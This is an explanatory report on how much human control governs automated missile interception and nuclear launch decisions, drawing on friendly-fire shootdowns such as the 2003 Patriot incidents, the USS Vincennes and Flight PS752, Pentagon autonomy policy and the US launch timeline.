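# Human control over military AI decisions: missile interception and nuclear launch

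## The two decisions and the degrees of human control

Armed forces are giving machines more of the work that leads to firing a weapon, and the debate over human control is about which parts of that work people must keep. Missile interception and nuclear launch lie near opposite extremes. Many warships carry a gun that can fire at an incoming missile by itself, since the crew may have only seconds to react. The United States requires a decision by the President for a nuclear launch, and several other nuclear-armed states have also said that only a human may decide. The reasons for treating these two cases differently matter because many military systems fall between them, such as drones that search for their own targets and software that lists targets for a commander to approve.

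### A ship's gun and a nuclear launch

The gun on American ships is the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre weapon. According to the U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), it is the innermost layer of a ship's defences and deals with missiles and aircraft that have got past the outer layers. Michael Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) explains that a person normally controls the gun directly. If more threats come in than a person can track and engage, the operator switches on an automatic mode, and the gun then engages them faster than any human could. The Navy has used the Phalanx since 1980, recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

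Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. In the United States, the President alone can make that decision. If American warning systems detected an attack or an anomaly, the President would join an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and other advisers, according to the *Defense Primer* (2024) on nuclear command by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress. The advisers can give their views, but once the President orders a launch, their job is to pass on the order and carry it out. Erin Dumbacher adds in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* that sole presidential authority also serves to prevent rogue commanders, or mistakes in silos, submarines or bombers, from causing a launch.

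Speed, the usual explanation for treating the two decisions differently, explains less than it seems to. Machines fire interceptors because a person cannot keep up with a salvo of missiles that are seconds away, but a President with a few minutes to judge a warning also has little time. If lack of time were enough to justify delegation (letting a machine take a decision within limits that people set beforehand), it would also be an argument for automatic nuclear launch, though a somewhat weaker one.

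The rest of the explanation has to come from what the weapon hits and what happens if the warning is wrong. Phalanx fires at an object close to the ship, usually one with nobody aboard, while nuclear warheads hit a country. An operator can stop the gun in the middle of a burst, but nobody can call back a ballistic missile. If the gun fires at the wrong thing, it may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, but the harm usually ends there. A nuclear launch on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. A ship that holds fire may sink, whereas a country that waits may still have submarines from which to retaliate.

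In July 2026 three members of the US House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. It would require human oversight, approval or a human in the loop for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, but would exempt missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

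### The steps of an engagement

Talk of whether "the machine decides" tends to go wrong early, because a good deal happens before and after the trigger. An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target, from the decision to fire to the result. Together with the work that leads up to it, it takes six steps:

1. **Detect:** a sensor picks up that something is there.
2. **Track:** the system follows the object and computes its speed and course.
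3. **Identify:** a person or a program classes it as an enemy missile and not, for instance, a returning helicopter.
4. **Decide:** a person or a program settles whether to fire.
5. **Fire.**
6. **Assess:** a person or a program checks whether the shot worked and whether to fire again.

In automatic mode, Phalanx handles search, threat evaluation, tracking, firing, kill assessment and cease-fire. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one radar searches and another tracks, the fire control follows both the incoming target and the outgoing rounds, and the crew has a manual override. *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an older Department of Defense fact sheet, lists the six jobs among those that separate systems usually perform. Combining them in one system made the gun unusual. If separate systems can perform these jobs, a navy can automate some and leave the others to people.

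Armed forces split the steps between people and software in different ways. During Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the software on each drone could still adjust the flight path after the radio link failed, help to identify and rank targets, and set off the charge on impact. The Altius, a drone from the American defence company Anduril, can run the whole sequence alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort.

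In the nuclear chain, too, machines do much of the detecting and tracking, and a person keeps the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates that the American network for nuclear command and warning has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. American policy requires human involvement in more than the decision itself. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, promises to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" clearly covers the officer who tells the President that a warning looks real, but it is much less clear whether it also limits the software that turns sensor readings into a warning.

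### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role at the moment of decision. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot fire until a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine fires by itself and nobody can step in during the engagement.

The Department of Defense defines its own categories in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. They are based on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons notes that they do not depend on how sophisticated the technology is.

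| Loop term | Closest Pentagon category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous: engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | A guided missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous: selects and engages targets, but an operator can intervene and end the engagement | Phalanx in automatic mode |
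| Out of the loop | Autonomous, without supervision during the engagement | A drone that hunts for targets with no radio link |

The match is rough. A semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses the target. The operator can choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. Choosing a formation is a single decision that may lead to several engagements, and the operator does not have to approve each one. Just Security describes a difficult case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The Directive does not make clear whether the drones may then search for the tanks one at a time, and it is uncertain whether the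 commander who approved the original target is to blame if the search goes wrong.

The Congressional Research Service and the Department of Defense define "autonomous" differently. The Service uses the word for weapons with a human out of the loop and treats supervised weapons as a separate category. In the Department's glossary, supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones, because they too can select and engage targets with no further input after activation. Under the Department's definition, Phalanx in automatic mode is a supervised autonomous weapon system, and a ban on autonomous weapons would cover it unless the ban made an exception, as the House bill does.

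The glossary also requires that the supervising operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Someone who watches a screen but cannot react in time does not meet this condition, which is demanding when a missile is seconds away.

The label also depends on how a weapon is used, not only on its hardware. Phalanx has a manual and an automatic mode. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having a human on the loop, but operators run it with a human in the loop. It can be hard for outsiders to tell how much control a human has, as with the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. Its maker says that a human operator carries out its strikes in full. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without any data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, but the company disputes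 this.

### Control before the engagement

People also shape what a weapon does long before it fires. Engineers choose which objects it can recognise. Testers measure how often it makes mistakes, and commanders write rules of engagement, the orders governing when and against whom troops may use force. A commander can also restrict the weapon to a particular area of sea or time of day. Finally, someone decides to switch it on.

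Directive 3000.09 relies heavily on these earlier decisions. It calls for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, controls that a trained operator can readily understand, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request the operator's input. The directive's overarching standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which lets the degree of human involvement vary with the weapon and its use. The Congressional Research Service interprets judgment as human involvement in how, when, where and why a force uses the weapon, which does not require manual control. Many other states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase the United States has consistently opposed.

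Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the Directive, concludes that people should perhaps stop talking about loops altogether. He imagines an air-to-air missile with AI-enabled targeting, fired where no radio signal gets through. A commander has authorised the use of force, and an operator launches the missile. It then turns on its seeker, looks for a target and destroys it, and nobody can overrule it after launch. In loop language the human is "out", which sounds as if no one decided anything, although two people did. Horowitz compares the shot with older radar-guided missiles, where the accountable human decision also comes at launch. He argues that the term "loop" implies continuous supervision, which even ordinary weapons have never had.

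Horowitz is right about the missile, but his argument gets weaker the longer a weapon stays active and the more varied its surroundings. Whoever switches a system on approves a class of future shots in advance, and that approval is only as good as the person's forecast of what the weapon will encounter. The forecast is easy for a missile that flies briefly into a sky full of enemy bombers, but close to guesswork for a drone that circles all afternoon above a road used by both soldiers and refugees. Horowitz grants that a "cleaner" battlefield makes autonomy easier to justify and that an autonomous tank would probably need a good deal of human oversight. The loop terms are still useful for describing what a person can do once the engagement has begun, which matters most when the earlier decisions were made with little knowledge of what the weapon would encounter.

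Control in advance also depends on people setting suitable requirements and monitoring systems after deployment. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of Congress, published a survey of 10 officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said that its requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The group that helps to teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is tiny, some of the projects were at an early stage, and they included surveillance tools as well as weapons. Still, unless someone monitors a fielded system, nobody will learn that the tests used to justify switching it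 on have gone out of date.

Horowitz makes an exception only for nuclear weapons. He finds the Posture Review's promise of a human in the loop awkwardly phrased but arguably sensible, given how destructive the weapons are. The exception bears on his general argument because a President could in principle write down the conditions for a launch, have engineers test the system and then switch it on. Accountable people would have exercised judgment beforehand, just as they did with the missile. To rule this out, a government has to require a human decision at the time of launch, which is what "a human in the loop" expresses.

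### Three kinds of automation

The phrase "military AI" covers at least three technologies that fail in different ways. The oldest is automation by fixed rules. The Navy tested the Phalanx gun operationally aboard the USS *Bigelow* in 1977, decades before modern machine learning, and engineers specified in advance what it should treat as a threat. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys enemy radar transmitters, did not need machine learning either, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Such a system fails when something harmless fits the rule or something dangerous does not, though testers can at least read the rule.

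In machine-learned recognition, a program extracts the pattern of a target, such as a tank, from many example images instead of following a written description. It may fail on a tank under netting or on snow for reasons its makers cannot easily predict. Ukrainian drones already routinely use such software to recognise targets, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. How far anyone has gone beyond that is uncertain. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U drone can find, select and strike targets without an operator. CSIS also calls the V2U fully autonomous, yet maintains that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy.

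Militaries have so far used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mostly for advice. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has said that the Pentagon and other security agencies use its models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers such models "simply not reliable enough" for that.

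Both sides of the debate apply conclusions about one technology to another. Four decades of experience with Phalanx are poor evidence that a language model could safely choose targets, and the unreliability of language models is no reason to stop using Phalanx. People could easily make this mistake about the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which came to include a question about incoming missiles.

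Advisory software also fits poorly into categories based on who selects the target. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine describes current practice as one in which a human initiates actions, and future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which would still allow a program to do nearly everything before the decision. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands many munitions from a server. This definition would include a program that assigns drones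 to targets and sends them out. It would still exclude a language model that gives an officer a ranked list of targets, because the officer approves each strike, even if he has only thirty seconds per name and never rejects one.

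## Automatic missile interception and its errors

A weapon that shoots down missiles needs to tell a missile from everything else in the sky. This is fairly easy for Phalanx, because the gun fires only at things very close to the ship. Aegis, Patriot and Iron Dome hit targets much farther away, in airspace that friendly military aircraft and sometimes airliners also use. The worst accidents with long-range air defences have come from hitting the wrong object.

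### From radar contact to launch

In automatic mode, Phalanx fires at an object if its computer calculates that the object's speed and course threaten the ship.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, launches missiles with a much longer range. Its radar tracks many objects at once, and its computers share the tracks with other ships. The Navy never claimed that Aegis could recognise the type of aircraft it was tracking, according to a senior reviewer in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988); people had to make that judgment. The crew can order each launch by hand or enter rules in advance that describe a class of threat by features such as speed, height, range and direction. Depending on the setting, Aegis then either recommends firing at anything that fits a rule or fires unless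 someone stops it.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system, intercepts a target. A radar detects an object and sends the data to a control station, where a computer calculates where the interceptor should meet it. The interceptor flies towards that point, takes corrections by radio and uses its own radar at the end. Before the interception, the computer has to classify the object from its flight profile and from IFF (identification friend or foe), an automatic radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers.

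John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, describes Patriot's two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. In both modes, the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight.

Israel built Iron Dome to intercept short-range rockets. The system first predicts where each rocket will land. It lets rockets fall on open ground, and prepares an interceptor if it predicts a hit on a town or base that the army has marked for protection. Public descriptions usually include an operator who approves the launch, but they also mention an automatic mode, with little detail on how crews use it during a heavy salvo.

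| System | When a person controls each shot | When the system fires by itself | What the crew still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | The operator fires the gun | It fires at objects whose motion fits its threat criteria | Switching the mode on, manual override |
| Aegis | The operator orders each launch | It launches at tracks that fit rules the crew has entered | The rules, including sectors and ranges; a switch that blocks all launches; veto |
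| Patriot | The operator authorises each engagement | It fires at what it has classified as a threat | The mode, whether launchers are ready or on standby, abort in flight |
| Iron Dome | The operator approves a shot that the computer proposes | Public sources give few details | Which areas to protect, the mode, veto |

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard operated almost entirely on its own once someone authorized it. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for a weapon meant for the first salvo of a nuclear war, with little else flying at that height. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft and misidentification is much more likely. He also objects that the automatic mode gives operators few chances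 to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles came in too fast for the semi-automatic mode. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but nobody died, and the Army ended the war with a good deal of confidence in the system.

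### How much time there is

A missile that skims the waves stays below the horizon until it is close. For a radar at height *h₁* and a missile at height *h₂*, both in metres, the greatest distance in kilometres at which the radar can detect it is

*d* = 4.12 (√*h₁* + √*h₂*)

The constant 4.12 comes from the Earth's radius, which engineers enlarge by a third because the atmosphere bends radar beams slightly downwards. With the radar 20 metres up and the missile at 5 metres, *d* is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second takes about 31 seconds.

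The crew can use only part of this time. Suppose the crew wants to stop the faster missile at least 5 kilometres away, with an interceptor that also averages 900 metres per second. The missile reaches that point about 25 seconds after it comes over the horizon, and the interceptor needs nearly 6 seconds to get there. That leaves 19 or 20 seconds before launch for detection, tracking, identification and the decision to fire.

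A captain who wants a second try has even less time. If it takes five seconds to see whether the first interceptor worked, and the second interception can happen as close as 2 kilometres away, the first interceptor must launch when the missile is 17 kilometres away, 12 seconds after it appeared. A person can press a button in that time but can't check much, and if four missiles arrive together, there is no time to deal with them one by one.

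The ship has only 31 seconds partly because its radar is on a mast. A powerful enough radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile from about 235 kilometres, giving the ship more than four minutes. A navy that keeps such aircraft in the air therefore has less need of an automatic mode than one that relies on mast-mounted radar.

Ballistic missiles rise far above the horizon, so sensors can detect them earlier. Course slides on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a flight time of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for its longer-range Al Hussein. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour, which gives people defending a whole country time to confer about the track and authorise the interceptors themselves. A Patriot battery near the target has less time than these figures suggest, because it can act only near the end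 of the flight. Hawley considers its ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for a person to direct step by step.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot interceptor hit it at about 18,000 feet. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent the object an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

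The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out how so many safeguards failed together:

- Programmers had based Patriot's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not on those that Iraq was likely to have. The criteria were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land fitted them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery.
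- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew spoke to headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.
- The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

British investigators thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The American inquiry put more weight on the Tornado's lack of an IFF response. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). These findings can both be true, because the crew did what the Army had taught them and that training was poor.

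After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so Patriot could keep tracking and classifying but could not fire.

On 2 April a battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley, radar interference had produced a false track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. But the system was in automatic mode and hadn't fired only because no launcher was ready. When the batteries followed the order, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew to the missile's expected position, searched with its own radar and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

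US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different version. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for a missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile. Each report made operators at the other sites more confident, and the command centre then ordered two launches. The summary that Central Command released did not explain how operators could confuse a jet with a much faster missile.

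The two accounts differ on whether anybody decided to fire. In Central Command's version, people gave the order based on bad information. In Hawley's, an officer unintentionally triggered a launch because he did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. Hawley led the Army's later work on the human causes of the shootdowns, and his version explains the false track, which the published summary does not. But he wrote 14 years later in what he calls a mostly personal story, so his account does not settle the question. In either version, the separate reports were weaker confirmation than they seemed, because everyone was looking at similar radar data and expecting missiles.

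In a third case, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf, and the pilot fired first, disabling the battery with a radar-seeking missile. Nobody was hurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

The campaign also shows Patriot's value. Patriot fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of the nine did any damage. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight certain successes and a probable ninth. It added that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of these missiles.

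Patriot's error rate differs greatly depending on whether it is measured per sortie or per engagement. The system shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very rare mistake makes up a large share of engagements. The Board concluded that the Army had set up a largely automatic system for heavy missile attacks and then used it in a war with few missiles and a great many aircraft.

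### The USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The *Vincennes*, which had the Aegis combat system, fired two missiles and destroyed the airliner. All 290 people aboard died, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported.

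Aegis had recorded the flight correctly. The airliner was climbing steadily and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. But the crew told Captain Rogers that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

The crew's first mistake was to misidentify the airliner. Early in the flight, an operator picked up an IFF code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced the contact as one. The airliner was not sending that code. Investigators thought the signal might have come from a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas. The equipment's interrogation area did not automatically follow a selected target, so the operator may have kept interrogating the airfield after the airliner had left. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

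The second mistake concerned altitude. In the last half-minute before the decision, a member of the watch team reported over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, although his own console should have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the correct figures on his screen but passed the report on without looking at them. The large displays that Rogers used could not show altitude in real time.

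Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers heard of the threat about four minutes before that decision and had less than a minute to make it. He was also directing the fight with the boats, with one of his guns jammed. The airliner, which the ship's team took for a fighter, had not answered repeated warnings on military and emergency frequencies. An adviser urged him to fire when it was 20 miles away, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He gave the order at about nine miles.

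Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, pointed to stress, task fixation and "unconscious distortion of data", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. A medical team that examined the case used the term "scenario fulfillment". The watchstander was sure he was looking at an attack, so his mind may have rejected figures that did not fit. *The Vicennes incident* explores a more technical explanation, a mix-up between the computer's track numbers for the airliner and another aircraft. If that happened, someone may have read out genuine figures for the wrong plane, and the way the software handled track numbers would be partly to blame.

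The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would have had no time to resolve the doubt. If Crowe was right, a careful crew with correct data might also have fired.

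American captains in the Gulf had reason to fear waiting too long to fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the ship did not fire in its own defence. The Navy then issued clearer rules telling captains that they need not take the first hit, and the *Vincennes* was operating under those rules in July 1988.

### Ukraine International Flight 752

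On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner about five minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its forces expected retaliation.

The missile unit had recently been moved but not realigned, so its radar showed directions that were off by 107 degrees, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), which reports the findings of Iran's civil aviation authority. An airliner leaving Tehran's airport looked like a hostile target flying towards the city. The military coordination centre had cleared the flight for departure, but the operator broke the rules by firing the first missile without the centre's confirmation. The head of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force said soon afterwards that the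 operator had had ten seconds to decide.

Iran's investigators called the misalignment a human error that started a "hazard chain", as DW reported. Their account describes the sequence adequately but places the blame low in the chain of command. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, by a Canadian team, blames the whole command system, arguing that the unit's superiors should have noticed an error of more than 100 degrees and that such a unit should normally work as part of a larger network. This objection deserves weight because the Iranian state was investigating its own forces.

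The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was also working almost alone, with a bad connection to people who could have told its crew what was flying. The Army calls such a battery "autonomous", meaning that it is cut off from higher command, whatever mode its computer is in. A crew can have full manual control and still be autonomous in this sense, and manual control may not make it any safer.

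### Friendly fire in recent wars

In December 2024, the Aegis-equipped cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a Navy investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed. This accident resembles the 2003 accidents more than a case of a computer going wrong by itself.

The case most often linked to AI happened in March 2026, during the war with Iran. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reports that Central Command first said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* connected the loss with the argument over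 fully automated weapons.

According to a later Wall Street Journal report, relayed in Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*, a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired the three missiles. If the Journal is right, a fighter shot down the F-15s, not an automatic battery. The Congressional Research Service listed the aircraft as friendly-fire losses in September, as Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, but that listing does not establish the cause. American officials believe that another American fighter hit the F-16 that crashed near Iran on 4 December 2026, according to Gordon (2026) in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*. Neither incident is good evidence for or against automatic missile defence.

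### Whose errors these were

In the two Patriot shootdowns, the system showed its crew a false target. On the *Vincennes*, the sensors tracked the aircraft's movements correctly, but people got them wrong. The Iranian case had elements of both, since the unit's radar detected a real object but displayed it in the wrong direction because of how people had set it up.

The two errors called for different remedies. Narrower classification criteria would probably have saved the Tornado, but they would not have helped Flight 655, whose altitude the crew could already read on a screen. A display that showed Rogers the altitude might have helped in that case, but not in the Tornado's, where the software had labelled the aircraft as a missile.

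A rule that a person must approve every shot would not have prevented the worst cases. The four shootdowns killed 469 people, and 466 of them were on the two airliners that a person decided to fire on. These two cases show that a human decision can fail completely when the person has one minute and bad information. The death tolls don't show whether people or machines make more mistakes, because they come from a few famous accidents and reflect how many seats an airliner has.

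Aegis might still have shot down Flight 655 if it had operated without the crew, because it could not tell an airliner from a fighter. If it had been set to fire at any unidentified aircraft closing on the ship, it might well have fired earlier, while Rogers was still waiting for better evidence. The crew did not discover the mistake in the extra time his hesitation gave them.

The cases also weaken the claim that defensive fire carries little risk. That claim rests largely on missiles having nobody aboard, but an operator or a computer must first correctly identify the object as a missile, and in 2003 that identification failed. The claim is strongest for a gun like Phalanx, which can hit only what is already close to the ship. It is much weaker for a battery that covers busy airspace, where the people at risk may have no part in the fighting. Holding fire can also kill people, as the *Stark*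 showed, so the expected harm from firing has to be weighed against the expected harm from holding fire.

### What changed after 2003

The Army first responded by reducing automation. In a July 2003 briefing, it recommended that crews operate Patriot manually, avoid autonomous fire units and mark out safe areas for friendly aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). It also admitted that earlier exercises had shown too low a rate of positive identification. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the encrypted IFF after so many poor results in training. It asked for an IFF repair, safe return corridors and software that gave operators more control.

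The British board's recommendations were more practical. The commander who reviewed them wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a controller after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Either measure would have revealed the Tornado's fault before the aircraft was shot down.

The biggest change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each engagement. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before such approval could. In his view, the order took Patriot out of the fight and did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that needed stopping. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017. They make another friendly-fire shootdown like that of the Tornado less likely, but they were not tested against a real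 salvo in that war.

The Army also added checks to the chain of command and included accidents like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors taught crews to question the system's classification. Hawley regards the admission that Patriot can be wrong as perhaps the most important change. He was much less satisfied with the rest. Courses had not become substantially longer, and the Army moved operators to other jobs before they became highly skilled. In tests of new software, mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events did not follow the script.

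For about 20 years, official policy had required "positive human control" over such systems, but Hawley found that nobody had clearly defined it. In practice it could mean little more than a person sitting at the console. He argues that a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one, whichever mode is selected. He would keep the automatic mode, because a large salvo would overwhelm operators trying to approve each shot. Crews can trust a machine too little as well as too much, and experiments on automation bias offer evidence on how far training can correct either habit.

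### Golden Dome

The next large step is Golden Dome, the planned missile defence of the US homeland, which President Trump ordered in January 2025. His executive order calls for defences against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, with sensors in orbit and interceptors on the ground and in space. Some of the interceptors would hit missiles soon after launch. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion and named General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force to run the programme.

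Much less is public about who or what would decide to fire. The order does not specify a mode of control, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published rules for when software could launch an interceptor without approval. Golden Dome will need a network that joins sensors and weapons from several services, and software that matches many tracks to many interceptors. That much automation is hard to avoid, but a person could still approve each engagement, approve a whole defensive plan at once, or only watch.

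A single rule on human control for all of Golden Dome would repeat the mistake that Hawley found in Patriot, which inherited a mode built for the edge of space and used it among aircraft. The upper layers of Golden Dome would intercept long-range missiles where no airliners fly, and operators would have some minutes to decide unless the interception came early. The lowest layer would intercept cruise missiles, with less time to decide and far more aircraft that could be mistaken for missiles. American air traffic controllers handle more than 40,000 flights on an average day, about as many as the coalition flew in the month that the Defense Science Board examined.

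The error rate from Iraq would not apply directly to airliners, since they follow filed routes and broadcast who they are. But airliners have been shot down despite these safeguards. Flight 655 was in a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian code, and the military that shot down Flight 752 had cleared it to fly.

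## Nuclear launch decisions and false warnings of attack

Like a Patriot crew, officers who watch for a nuclear attack must first work out whether the object on the screen is a missile and where it is going. They have more sensors, and for a missile fired from Russia they have about half an hour instead of a minute. Assessing the warning, reaching the President and carrying out the order take up most of that half-hour, which leaves the President little time to decide.

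### The American launch sequence

American satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engine, and ground radars later track the missile in flight. A fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other. The military calls this cross-check "dual phenomenology", according to the Congressional Research Service. Two commands assess the data: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

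*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a detailed public timetable for an attack from Russian soil. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer before he became a critic of quick launch.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the exhaust and sends the data to the command posts |
| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
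| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the President and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the President on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and crews confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The President hears updates, deliberates and may consult others |
| 17–17.5 | The President gives the order and proves his identity with codes |
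| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

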